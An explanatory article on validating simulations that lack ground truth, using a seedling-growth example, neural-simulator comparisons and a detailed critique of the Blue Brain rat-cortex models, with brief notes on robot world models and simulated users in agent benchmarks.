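# Validating simulations that lack ground truth, from brain models to AI world models

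## What validation means when the truth cannot be looked up

A simulation is a computer program that imitates a real system. Scientists and engineers use simulations when experiments on the system itself would be slow, costly, dangerous or impossible. Validation means finding out whether a simulation's output is close enough to the real system's behaviour for a particular use, usually by comparing the two. For example, an engineer who has simulated the flow of air around a wing can put the wing in a wind tunnel, measure the flow and compare the results. For many newer simulations, no such test exists, or few people can afford to run it often. This is true to some degree of detailed models of brain tissue, learned simulators that replace a robot's surroundings, and language models that play customers.

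A brain-tissue model computes the voltage of every neuron over time and the spikes (brief electrical pulses) that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) built a model of a region of the rat's cortex that processes touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. They assembled it from laboratory measurements of cell shapes, electrical properties and synapses. In the model, they can rewire one class of neurons and see what happens to the rest, which is very hard to do in a living animal.

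In robotics, the simulation imitates a robot and the room it is in. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that it uses to choose movements from camera images and an instruction. Testing a policy ordinarily takes a physical robot and a person to operate it. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what an environment will do next given the robot's actions, can replace both. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from one real camera image. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. This loop repeats for 30 seconds of video. A second model, which can read both images and text, then scores the video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task.

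Some tests of AI agents, programs that carry out requests by operating tools such as a booking system, use simulated customers. The best-known is τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). A language model receives a written role, such as a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with the agent in that role. The agent passes if its replies contain the information the customer asked for and the database ends up in the one correct state. The language model is the simulated user, and it represents the airline's or shop's real customers.

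### Six measurements of a seedling

The vocabulary of validation is easiest to learn from a small example. Suppose a gardener measures a seedling's height at noon on six days and wants to predict it with a straight line, height = a + b × day, where a and b are free parameters. The gardener chooses a and b using only the first five measurements.

| Day | Measured height (cm) | Height on the line (cm) | Difference (cm) |
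|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.06 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 4.03 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 6.20 | 6.00 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 7.80 | 7.97 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 9.94 | +0.06 |
| 6 | 10.90 | 11.91 | −1.01 |

The *target* is the real system that the simulation represents, here the seedling. *Ground truth* means trustworthy measurements of the exact quantity in the target that the simulation must predict. For a prediction about height on day six, ground truth is the height on day six, measured with a good ruler. Heights on other days and the number of leaves are not ground truth for that prediction.

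*Calibration* is the adjustment of free parameters until the output matches chosen data. The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared differences over the five days, which gives a = 0.09 and b = 1.97. The line then passes within 0.2 cm of every point, but this is weak evidence about the seedling because the gardener chose the parameters to make the line fit.

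*Validation* tests a simulation for a stated use by comparing its output with *held-out data*, which are data from the target that played no part in building or calibrating the simulation. In this example, the only held-out data point is the sixth. The line misses it by a centimetre, five times its worst error on the first five days, because growth has begun to slow. That error is acceptable if the use is to predict whether the plant will touch a lid 15 cm up, but it is too large for someone who sells seedlings by the centimetre.

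Held-out data are easy to use up, because they no longer provide an independent test once a model has been fitted to them. If the gardener looks at day six, replaces the line with a curve that flattens, and fits that curve to all six points, it will do well on day six, and the gardener will need data from day seven to test it.

*Verification* checks whether the computer solves the model's equations correctly, regardless of how well those equations describe the target. Suppose a bug in the gardener's program cuts b from 1.97 to 1.9. The program then predicts 11.49 cm for day six, where the equation gives 11.91, but the measured height is 10.90, so the faulty prediction is the closer one. Because a fault in the program can offset a fault in the model, a good match with data does not prove that the program is correct. Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) therefore hold, in *Rigorous Neural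 Network Simulations*, that only a verified program can reasonably go on to validation.

### One neural network on two machines

The gardener's rounding bug has a close counterpart in neuroscience. In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) compared the activity of one neural model on two simulators, while Trensch and colleagues, in the companion study, traced the causes of the differences. The model, which Eugene Izhikevich published in 2006, has 800 excitatory neurons, which push the cells they contact towards firing, and 200 inhibitory ones, which hold them back. Each neuron sends connections to 100 others. One version was Izhikevich's program in C. The other ran on SpiNNaker, a computer built from many small processors for simulating neural networks. To save power, SpiNNaker stores numbers in fixed-point form, with a set number of binary digits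 after the point.

The team let the C program run for five hours of simulated time while its synapses changed with experience, and saved the strengths of all connections after each hour, which gave five network states. They then switched learning off, loaded each state into both simulators with the same wiring, delays and random input, and recorded 60 seconds of spikes from each simulator.

Nobody expected the two recordings to agree spike for spike, since tiny rounding differences soon throw individual spikes out of step. Gutzen and colleagues therefore compared distributions. For single neurons they took the firing rate, the intervals between spikes, and a measure of regularity called the local coefficient of variation, or LV. If I₁, I₂, … Iₙ are a neuron's successive intervals, then

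LV = 3/(n − 1) × Σ [(Iᵢ − Iᵢ₊₁)/(Iᵢ + Iᵢ₊₁)]².

A neuron that fires at regular intervals has an LV of 0, and one that fires at random moments has an LV of about 1. For pairs of neurons, they computed how strongly the spike counts rise and fall together in windows of 2 and 100 milliseconds. For the whole network, they counted repeating spike patterns and examined the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how far a few shared rhythms dominate the activity. They summarised most differences by the effect size d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

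| Stage of the SpiNNaker version | Firing rate | Regularity (LV) | Correlation (2 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the numerical refinements | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After better equation-solving and number formats | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| After the repair of a timing fault | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The figures in the top row come from one network state, and the others are averages over all five. At the first stage, eight neurons on SpiNNaker had bouts of firing a thousand times a second because their voltage had exceeded the largest number the format can hold and wrapped round to a negative value. The refinements fixed this, and rates and correlations then matched almost perfectly, but the SpiNNaker neurons now fired far too regularly. A team that checked only rates and correlations would have stopped there. Trensch and colleagues saw the problem in the LV and traced it to an error that made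 spikes slightly late, in the code that detects when a neuron crosses its firing threshold.

Even the final match was partial. Formal tests rejected equality for every distribution except that of the eigenvalues. The effect size for the eigenvalues was also practically zero, but this is uninformative because the effect size compares averages, and the eigenvalues of any correlation matrix average exactly 1. The strongly correlated groups consisted of different neurons in the two simulations. Gutzen and colleagues judged the SpiNNaker version acceptable for reproducing the model's behaviour qualitatively, but not for analyses that need statistically equal distributions.

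All of this work was verification. Trensch and colleagues name the mammalian cortex as the target, but they compared the programs only with each other, not with recordings from any cortex. They propose the word "substantiation" for measuring the agreement of two programs, so that nobody mistakes it for validation. The C program's spikes served as the reference in place of ground truth, and the team changed that program during the work after finding problems with its own numerical methods. Both versions send out spikes only on a one-millisecond grid. If the grid distorts the activity of both in the same way, comparing them cannot reveal the distortion.

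van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, ran a similar comparison on a larger scale, with a model of 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. They judged SpiNNaker and NEST, a widely used simulation program, against a third solution from NEST in which spikes can fall between the grid points. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds the two reached similar accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the exact solution of the model's equations, and a brain that does not obey those equations would leave the result unchanged.

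### Why valid parts do not make a valid network

Builders of brain models often test individual neurons first. They inject a current into a model neuron, compare its response with that of a real neuron, and assemble the network from neurons that pass. This is reasonable because different laboratories can measure single cells well, whereas network activity usually has to be recorded in a living animal and varies a great deal between animals. Gutzen and colleagues object to inferring that a network is accurate because its neurons are. The modeller also has to assume how the cells combine into a network, and tests on isolated cells do not examine that assumption.

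Small errors can also grow. The equation for each neuron's voltage in Izhikevich's model contains the constant 0.04, which SpiNNaker's standard number format stores as 0.03997802. At a voltage of −75 millivolts, with the other variables at zero, the rate of change should be −10.00 but comes out as −10.12. The neuron reaches its threshold a little late, which delays all its later spikes, and each late spike reaches other neurons late as well. A single-cell test with a reasonable tolerance could easily miss this error. The experiment does not quite prove the general claim, because its parts were slightly faulty. But a real test can only show that a part is correct to within some tolerance, and Trensch and colleagues found that even small deviations in individual neurons showed up in the activity of the network.

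A simulation can also match a complicated statistic while getting a simpler one wrong. At the middle stage in the table, pairs of neurons were correlated as they should be, but individual neurons fired with the wrong regularity.

### Three ways to lack ground truth

Validation, unlike verification, requires measuring the target. That measurement can go wrong in three ways, which need different remedies.

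**Nobody has measured the quantity.** This is a constant problem in brain modelling. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism, even if 90 percent of the neurons counts as the whole. Trensch and colleagues add that some quantities cannot be measured in living tissue at all, and give as an example any model that depends on how the synapses within a network change. The modeller can then only test the simulation on other quantities and use those results to argue that it gets the unmeasured one right. Some robot tests have the same problem. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that real safety trials are often infeasible, since a scene with broken glass or a hot stove can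 endanger the robot and the people near it.

**The measurement has a bias of unknown size.** Here the gardener has a height for day six, but the ruler has a worn end and reads too high by an unknown amount. Measuring again does not help, because every reading has the same error. Firing rates of neurons in living animals present the same problem. Researchers usually measure them with electrodes outside the cells, and Isbister and colleagues note that such recordings severely overestimate the rates "to an unknown degree". They responded by calibrating their model ten times, to targets ranging from one tenth of the recorded rates to the full rates. A group of neurons recorded at 5 spikes a second thus had targets from 0.5 to 5. They also had to use data from mice, adult rats and neighbouring regions to describe the cortex of a young rat, and each substitution may add its own error.

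**Each real-world test of a robot gives a sound measurement but takes so much work that researchers run few of them.** A robot can attempt a task in a real kitchen, and an observer can see whether it succeeded. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of attempts in tests of robot manipulation at 10 to 60. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 for a typical comparison of policies, because people have to log each outcome and reset the scene by hand.

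Success rates measured over a few trials are imprecise. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its success rate over n independent trials has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.98/√n. With 25 trials, that is about 20 percentage points either way, and for the difference between two policies with 25 trials each, it is about 28. Reducing the margin for one policy to ten points takes about 100 real trials, the number that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends for reporting a single rate. The same survey holds up as an example a robotics team that ran 50 per task. Unlike the error from a worn ruler, this margin shrinks with more measurement, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many trials.

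Simulated users mostly raise the same validation problems as simulated robots. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people, and needed 451 participants to cover the 165 tasks three times each. Spreading the participants across many tasks made the result for each task less precise, because with three people per task, the measured success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The participants were also paid volunteers acting out a written role. A traveller with a real ticket to change may be less patient or less clear than someone playing one, so the results from this small sample may also be biased by an unknown amount.

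## How the Blue Brain cortical models were checked

The Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, built two very detailed models of rat cortex, one published in 2015 and the other by Isbister and colleagues in 2026. Because no complete recording of real cortical activity exists, the evidence for the models is a long list of partial agreements with experiments. Some of these agreements are much weaker evidence than others, because the teams had already used the data to build the models.

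### Six steps from cells to activity

Markram, Muller and colleagues published the earlier model in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). It simulates a block of about 0.29 cubic millimetres from the cortex of a two-week-old rat, in the region that processes touch on the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team built it in six steps.

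1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain and stained them. Of these, 2,052 stained well enough to sort by shape, which gave 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 into the computer. Slicing cuts off branches, so an algorithm regrew the missing ones. It also produced extra cells by varying the angles and lengths of the branches.
2. They fitted the ion channels, which are pores in a neuron's membrane that produce its electrical behaviour. Nobody can count the channels all over a cell. An optimisation program therefore varied the densities of 13 kinds until the model cell's spikes had the right height, width and frequency. The team then tried each cell on stimuli that had played no part in the fitting, and kept the roughly 40 percent whose responses fell within the range of real cells.
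3. They placed the cells in the six layers of the cortex. Published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses, so the team counted again in six animals and found about 109,000.
4. They wired the cells. In the assembled tissue, axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) touch or nearly touch dendrites (the branches that receive input) at about 640 million places. The team kept some 37 million of these as synapses, chosen so that the number of synapses per connection and their density along the axons matched measurements.
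5. They set the strength and behaviour of the synapses. The data come from paired recordings, in which an experimenter makes one neuron fire and measures the voltage change in another. The model contains 1,941 types of connection between cells of different shapes. According to Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015), in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, experiments had characterised only around 1 percent of them. The team filled in the rest by rules, for example that all synapses between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, weaken with repeated use.
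6. They ran the assembled tissue on a supercomputer and compared its activity with experiments.

Data borrowed from other ages, regions or species can make a check hard to interpret. In the 2015 model, voltage signals faded along the long upper dendrites over a distance of 174 micrometres, compared with 273 in experiments. But those experiments used adult rats, whose dendrites are thicker. When Markram and colleagues considered only model cells with dendrites as thick as an adult's, the discrepancy largely disappeared. This is a good way to handle borrowed data because it tests whether the difference in thickness explains the discrepancy.

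Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues relied even more on borrowed data for the 2026 model, whose anatomy they describe in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. They scaled down an adult atlas to get the shape of the young rat's cortex, gave every region the same relative layer thicknesses, and mapped mouse cortex onto rat cortex with a simple linear transformation. A reviewer objected to all three choices. The team cited measurements showing that relative layer thickness in the hind-limb and whisker regions was the same for layer 6 but differed by 33 percent for layer 1. They agreed that the next version should improve on these choices, but didn't change this one because other studies already depended on it.

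### What "without parameter tuning" covers

Markram and colleagues wrote that their simulations reproduce "an array of in vitro and in vivo experiments without parameter tuning" (experiments in tissue slices and in living animals). This claim is about the network, since nobody adjusted the synapses until the tissue as a whole behaved as desired. The researchers did tune the individual parts extensively, most clearly the synapses.

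The team first gave the model's synapses published conductances, which determine how much current flows when a synapse is active. The resulting voltage changes were systematically too small. The team had reason to think the published values were too low, because an electrode at the cell body measures distant synapses poorly. They raised the conductances about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the model's responses matched the experiments. Model and experiment then correlated at r = 0.9, but this shows only that the calibration worked. The correction also assumes that the model has the right number of synapses per connection. If it has too few, the raised conductances would hide the error.

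For a better test, the team then averaged the corrected conductances over broad classes of connection, applied the averages to ten connection types it had not used, and compared the responses with recordings. The correlation fell to 0.6. With only ten points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. The rule for filling gaps may therefore be quite good or nearly useless, and the model uses it for the great majority of its connections.

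The network also needed two settings that synapse recordings don't supply. One is the calcium concentration in the fluid around the cells, which controls how readily synapses release transmitter. The other is a constant current that brings the neurons close to firing. The calcium level in living animals is about 0.9 to 1.1 millimolar, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 around the onset of sleep. Slice experiments usually use 2.0. Markram and colleagues used 1.0 in one simulation of "in-vivo-like" conditions and 1.25 in another, with different currents. They were exploring a range and reported what they did, but a reader should count these settings as choices when judging how well the model matched living animals.

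The best test of the 2015 model also involved calcium. At a calcium concentration of 2.0 millimolar, a simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons produced bursts roughly once a second, in which most of the tissue fired together. At 1.0 millimolar, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then recorded from real slices on a grid of electrodes at high and low calcium, and saw the same change. They had made the prediction before the experiment and did not use the recordings to build the model.

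However, the test was not very hard to pass. Lower calcium weakens synapses, and in the model it weakens excitation more than inhibition, a difference the team built in based on measurements. Many simpler networks with that property would also stop bursting. A more specific prediction is the calcium level at which the change occurs, which was between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar in simulations based on five different animals. An experiment that lowered calcium in small steps could test that prediction much more precisely.

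### Fixing each parameter at its own level

The 2026 model is about 140 times larger than its predecessor. It covers eight regions of the rat's touch cortex but leaves out the barrel cortex, which serves the whiskers. Isbister and colleagues turned the earlier practice into an explicit rule, which they call compartmentalization of parameters. Modellers who have fixed a parameter at one biological level must not change it at a higher level. For example, they take the strength of a synapse from paired recordings and must not adjust it later to make the whole network fire at the right rate.

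The rule guards against overfitting. A network like this has thousands of adjustable parameters, and someone free to adjust them all could make it produce almost any activity, even if its parts were wrong. Under the Blue Brain rule, the parts are settled beforehand, so activity that the modeller did not aim for is some evidence about whether they are right. The Allen Institute, by contrast, adjusted the strengths of the connections within its model of mouse visual cortex to match recorded firing rates.

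The rule had at least one exception. No good measurements existed for the connection from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, to the excitatory cells of layer 5. The team normally filled such gaps with the average of similar connections, but here they used the stronger of two because of firing rates they saw at a later stage of the modelling. The rule forbids this kind of adjustment, and although it changed only one connection among many, it affects how the model responds to touch.

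The reasoning behind the rule is also open to question. Isbister and colleagues argue that if a connection is valid at the level of single cells, "its contribution at the population level should be equally valid". Gutzen and colleagues rejected this inference from valid parts to a valid network, and a synapse measured in a slice may also behave differently in a living brain. The rule stops modellers from hiding errors in the parts by refitting synapses, but the errors remain, and fitting whatever is still adjustable at the next level will compensate for them.

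Three correlations serve as the evidence that the synapses are right:

| Property of the synapses | Number of comparisons | Correlation with experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the voltage response | 27 | 0.99 |
| Variability of the response from one trial to the next | 10 | 0.63 |
| Frequency of small responses that occur without a spike | 5 | 0.92 |

All three compare the model with data used to fit it. The team adjusted the conductance and the number of transmitter packets at each synapse until the size and variability of the responses matched the recordings, and they set the rate of spontaneous release in the same way. Isbister and colleagues state that they reused all available sources for validation because paired recordings are so scarce. The 0.99 is therefore a calibration result. The 0.63 is lower partly because a synapse cannot release less than one packet at a time, which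 sometimes limited the fitting. With five comparisons, a correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value from 0.2 to nearly 1.

The 2015 correlation of 0.6 is better evidence about the unmeasured synapses than the 0.99, because it used connections left out of the fit. A few similar checks on the new model gave mixed results. One pathway to the inhibitory cells of layer 6 was too strong, and another to the excitatory cells of layer 5 was too weak, compared with recordings of how thalamic fibres excite different cells.

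### Ten numbers for the missing brain

When the team first ran the model, it showed no activity, because cortical neurons receive much of their input from other parts of the brain, which the model leaves out. The team estimates that the full model is missing about two synapses for every one it contains. In the portion used for most simulations, a group of seven neighbouring columns with about 210,000 neurons, about seven are missing for every one included.

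Isbister and colleagues replaced this input with random noise, injected into every cell as a fluctuating conductance g:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D × χ(t)

Here χ(t) is random noise, and the other term pulls g back towards its mean g₀ over a time of about τ. As a result, g fluctuates around g₀ with a standard deviation of σ = √(Dτ/2). The team expressed g₀ as a percentage of each cell's resting conductance and fixed the ratio of σ to g₀ for the whole network. If the ratio is 0.4 and a cell's mean input is 20 percent of its resting conductance, the standard deviation is 8 percent of that conductance.

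The team counted layers 2 and 3 as one and divided the neurons in each layer into an excitatory and an inhibitory population, except in layer 1, which has only inhibitory cells. Each of the resulting nine populations has its own mean input. These nine means and the noise ratio are the ten parameters left free after the others were fixed. Ten is few for a model of this size, but the count leaves out the calcium level, which the team varied within the measured range, and the share of thalamic fibres that a simulated touch activates.

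The team set the nine means to match firing rates recorded in living rats. They first disconnected all the neurons and measured how fast each population fired for a given input. They then switched the connections on, measured the change in rates, and fitted a curve of the form C = α × exp(βU) + κ, where U is a population's rate without connections and C is its rate with them. They used the curve to estimate the U that would give the desired C, ran the network again, and corrected the curve. After five rounds of ten short simulations, the rates were close to their targets.

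Isbister and colleagues list the agreement with recorded firing rates in each layer first among their validations. By the definitions used here, it is calibration, because the procedure ran until the rates agreed. It did show that a stable solution exists. This was not guaranteed, since giving every cell the same input left some populations silent and others highly active, or made the whole network burst. Several inhibitory populations still could not fire slowly enough to meet the lowest targets because they fired even without outside input.

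A more informative check compared the fitted inputs with the number of synapses missing from the model. The team estimated this number for each population from the length of its dendrites and a typical density of 1.1 synapses per micrometre. Populations missing more synapses needed more injected input. The fitting procedure did not use these estimates, so the correlation supports the idea that the injected noise stands in for real missing connections. This pattern would be less expected if the noise mainly compensated for faulty synapses.

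### Five recreated experiments

After setting up the background activity, the team recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which they used to help choose the model's settings. In one of these two, experimenters had flicked a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat, and in the other, awake mice had touched an object with their whiskers. The team imitated both by activating 5, 10 or 15 percent of the thalamic fibres that reach the central column, with spike times drawn from recordings in the thalamus.

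The team ran the whisker flick with 72 combinations of settings and kept those whose responses resembled the living animal's. A combination passed if each population's response came no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, faded to half no more than 10 milliseconds later and to a quarter no more than 40 milliseconds later, and did not rise again afterwards. Responses that came too early also passed. Twenty-one combinations passed, and the team based the other three experiments on one that worked well for both kinds of touch.

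The match in timing is therefore partly a product of selection, but the selection involved only four settings, each affecting the entire network. These settings cannot give each layer its own timing, so the order in which the layers respond must come largely from the wiring. That order was mostly right. Inhibitory cells responded before excitatory ones, and cells further from the thalamic input responded later. However, the inhibitory cells of layer 4, which respond very early in the animal, responded late in the model. Responses were also too brief in the excitatory cells of layers 2 and 3, and too long in those of layer 4.

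#### Silencing layer 4

Isbister and colleagues simulated the remaining three experiments after fixing the model's settings. The first was based on a study by Varani and colleagues (2022), who used light to silence the excitatory cells of layer 4 while they moved a whisker. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 then responded less. Isbister and colleagues silenced 95 percent of these layer 4 cells in the model, choosing the strength to match the voltage drop seen in the animal, and the response in layers 2 and 3 also shrank.

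The team then left layer 4 active and cut only its connections to layers 2 and 3, which no laboratory can do at present. The result was almost the same, so they predict that layer 4 acts on cells in those layers directly rather than through inhibitory neurons. The agreement with Varani's experiment is a real test because the team did not fit the model to this effect. But the test is easy to pass, since any network in which layer 4 excites layers 2 and 3 would show a smaller response when layer 4 falls silent.

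#### Contrast in the visual cortex

Shapiro and colleagues (2022) had shown mice striped patterns of varying contrast and recorded from the visual cortex. At the same time they used light to activate PV cells, a common class of inhibitory neuron named after the protein parvalbumin. To describe how a neuron's firing depends on the contrast c, they fitted the curve

R(c) = Rmax × cⁿ/(cⁿ + c₅₀ⁿ) + m,

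where m is the response at the lowest contrast, Rmax the largest increase above it, n the steepness, and c₅₀ the contrast at which half the increase is reached.

The model covers a cortical area for touch and has no visual input, so the Blue Brain team represented the visual stimulus as moving stripes of activity in the thalamic fibres. They tried 45 versions and selected the one that made excitatory cells fire strongly enough and follow the expected contrast-response curve. The neurons' response to contrast was therefore a calibration target. The team did not tune how the light that activates PV cells would change that response. As in the mice, activating PV cells raised their own curves and lowered those of the excitatory cells.

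The model and the mouse data disagreed on other details. In the mice, some Sst cells, another inhibitory class, responded steadily to contrast, but the team found none that did so in the model. The model's PV cells also needed a higher contrast to reach half their response when the light was on, a shift that Shapiro and colleagues had not reported.

#### Signals in rate and in timing

Working with slices, Prince and colleagues (2021) stimulated ten excitatory neurons with a signal that switched between two states, encoded either in how often the neurons fired or in whether they fired together. They measured how much the firing of nearby inhibitory cells revealed about the signal. In the model, stimulating ten neurons revealed almost nothing, but stimulating a thousand gave a clear result.

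The team had expected a difference from the slice experiment because they simulated a living brain, where synapses are less reliable and the background is noisier. They also raised the firing rates of the stimulated cells, from 5 and 0.5 spikes a second to 30 and 10 in one version. PV cells carried the most information and Sst cells little. Because so many conditions changed, agreement or disagreement with the slice experiment is weak evidence about the model. The result is best read as a prediction for living animals, as Isbister and colleagues also describe it.

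#### A test suggested by a reviewer

*eLife* published *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* with its reviews and the authors' replies. One reviewer asked whether the model could also reproduce a paradoxical effect that Mahrach and colleagues (2020) had found in mice, where stimulating PV cells makes them fire less. The reviewer considered this a less trivial network phenomenon than the contrast experiment.

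The team found the effect in the model's layer 6 PV cells. As in the mice, it appeared only in deep layers. But the model showed it only during high-contrast stimulation, and it vanished when the input was constant, whereas the mice had shown it without any task. This partial success deserves more weight than its small place in the study suggests, because the team had not chosen the test and had built the model before anyone proposed the test.

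### Sorting the agreements

The table below separates calibration targets from two kinds of check. A part-level check compares a component or fitted value with data not used in the fit. A real test compares the network's behaviour with such data, so it counts as validation.

| Reported agreement | Model | Kind | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of synaptic responses, r = 0.9 | 2015 | Calibration target | Conductances raised until they matched |
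| Size of responses in ten other connection types, r = 0.6 | 2015 | Part-level check | Wide margin of error |
| Cells stained for seven marker proteins, by depth, r = 0.65 | 2015 | Part-level check | Tests the mix and placement of cells |
| Bursts disappear at low calcium | 2015 | Real test | Predicted first, then seen in slices |
| Synaptic size, variability and spontaneous release | 2026 | Calibration target | Same recordings used twice |
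| Input strength follows the number of missing synapses | 2026 | Part-level check | Counts not used in the fit |
| Average firing rates in each layer | 2026 | Calibration target | Matched by the fitting procedure |
| Many neurons fire rarely and a few fire often | 2026 | Real test | Only averages were fitted, but very different networks share this pattern |
| Timing of responses to whisker touch | 2026 | Mostly calibration | 21 of 72 settings kept; differences between layers were not fitted |
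| Silencing layer 4 weakens layers 2 and 3 | 2026 | Real test | Direction of the effect only |
| Contrast response of excitatory cells | 2026 | Calibration target | Stimulus chosen to produce it |
| Effect of PV stimulation on contrast response | 2026 | Real test | Main effect right, some details wrong |
| Information carried by inhibitory cells | 2026 | Prediction | Conditions differ from the experiment |
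| Paradoxical effect in PV cells | 2026 | Real test | Right depth, different conditions |

The closest numerical matches are nearly all to values the team had calibrated the model to match. The real tests mostly check the direction of an effect, such as whether a response rises or falls, and a wrong model has a fair chance of getting that right. Passing several of these tests by luck is harder, especially when, as here, the team used the same settings for all of them.

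### An unknown bias in the firing rates

The firing rates used as calibration targets are too high by an unknown factor. They come from electrodes outside the cells, and software assigns the recorded spikes to individual neurons. This method detects large, active neurons easily but misses those that stay silent during the recording, which inflates the average rate. For the whisker cortex, Isbister and colleagues cite estimates of 0.8 to 1.5 spikes a second from this method, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 from patch-clamp recordings, in which an electrode attaches to one cell. Patch-clamp estimates can also be inaccurate, since the method may favour larger cells or lower their firing rates.

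The team defined P as the true firing rate divided by the recorded rate. Its ten calibrations, for values of P from 0.1 to 1, assume P is the same for all nine populations. Suppose excitatory cells are recorded at 1 spike a second and inhibitory cells at 4, but the true fractions are 0.2 and 0.6. The real rates are then 0.2 and 2.4, a ratio of 1 to 12, but every version of the model would keep the ratio at 1 to 4.

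The team then used the model to estimate P. Whisker responses were realistic for values from 0.1 to 0.5, a range centered on 0.3. Olshausen and Field had argued in 2006 for a value between 0.1 and 0.3. In a separate study, Laquitaine and colleagues (2024) placed virtual electrodes in the model, ran ordinary sorting software on the simulated signals, and also arrived at about 0.3. In the full model of eight regions, activity was stable up to a target of 0.25, but the network burst at 0.3. At the 0.25 target, the busiest areas reached 0.30 to 0.35 of the recorded rates.

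Scientists routinely use models to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. The estimate of P is not circular, because the team did not use the same firing rates both to set P and to confirm it. The rates match at practically every value of P, so they are not evidence for any particular value. The evidence for low values comes from the timing of whisker responses. To compare the sizes of responses, the team divided the peak by the activity just before the stimulus. If the electrodes exaggerate both by the same factor, the factor cancels.

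But the estimate holds only if the model is right. If its excitatory connections were somewhat too strong, the network would burst at firing rates that real cortex sustains without bursting, and it would respond realistically only at low rates. The team observed this pattern, but the simulations cannot show whether it arises because true firing rates are low or because the model is overexcitable. The same problem affects the claim that real touch cortex cannot sustain higher rates without bursting.

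The figure of 0.3 is also less certain than it looks, because it is the middle of a range, 0.1 to 0.5, whose lower end is the lowest value the team tried. Had they started at 0.02 and found realistic responses there too, the middle would have been 0.26. The virtual-electrode study adds some evidence, since it could have come out differently, but it used the model at 0.3. It shows that the model, the electrodes and the sorting software are consistent at that value. The evidence would be stronger if the same procedure gave a clear mismatch with the model set to 0.6.

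It would be circular to argue that the model is valid because it behaves realistically at the true firing rate, and that the true firing rate is 0.3 because the model behaves realistically there. The whisker data can help estimate P or test the model, but they cannot fully support both, so independent evidence has to settle one of the two. Olshausen and Field's estimate provides some, since it predates the model.

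Better evidence may already exist in recordings by O'Connor and colleagues (2010), which one reviewer suggested. They attached electrodes to more than 100 single neurons across the layers of the whisker cortex, in mice performing the same task as in the awake whisker experiment. Unlike spike sorting, this method does not favour active cells. A comparison with these rates would test the value of 0.3 independently of the model. The team replied that they would take up the suggestion in a future model of the mouse's whisker cortex.

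### What the reviewers objected to

The model leaves out the whisker cortex, yet most of the recordings used to test its activity come from there, and the contrast experiment comes from the visual cortex. A reviewer asked whether any recordings from the modeled regions existed. The authors agreed that the mismatch is a weakness but knew of no similar data from the rest of the touch cortex. They pointed out that much of the data used to build the model also came from the whisker region. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results test whether the model behaves like generic sensory cortex and provide little evidence about what is special to the eight regions it represents.

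The same reviewer complained that the study showed hardly any raw activity. The authors had normalised most graphs by subtracting the activity before the stimulus and dividing by the peak. A population that rises from 1 to 3 spikes a second then gives the same curve as one that rises from 10 to 30, so a reader can judge the timing but not the rates. The authors added plots of individual spikes, distributions of firing rates and several videos. In a second round of review, the reviewer welcomed these additions but noted that most of the new videos and plots were still normalised, which "sort of defeats the purpose", and that the inhibitory populations were impossible to see. The reviewer called these points minor.

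A more serious objection concerned the claim that a single set of parameters reproduced all the experiments. The reviewer noted that the authors had run the model at different levels of outside input, which affect the results. The authors answered that the levels express uncertainty about the recordings, and that all the later experiments on the smaller portion of the model used one combination. That is true of the three experiments on layer 4, contrast and signalling, but not of the whole study, because different settings best matched the anaesthetised and awake animals. The three experiments also used the combination, with P at 0.3, at which the full model bursts. The full model, with 4.2 million neurons, has therefore not passed those tests in the state in which the smaller portion passed them.

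At the head of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, the editors report that the reviewers found the results solid but thought that a much smaller portion of the model could probably have produced them. Most of the simulations did use a smaller portion, either seven columns containing about 5 percent of the neurons or a single column of about 30,000 neurons. Much simpler models can also match some of the same data. The network of 77,169 neurons that van Albada and colleagues used to compare simulators leaves out cell shapes and connects neurons at random within each pair of populations. According to *neuroAIx-Framework*, the network's firing rates and irregular activity also match recordings from living animals.

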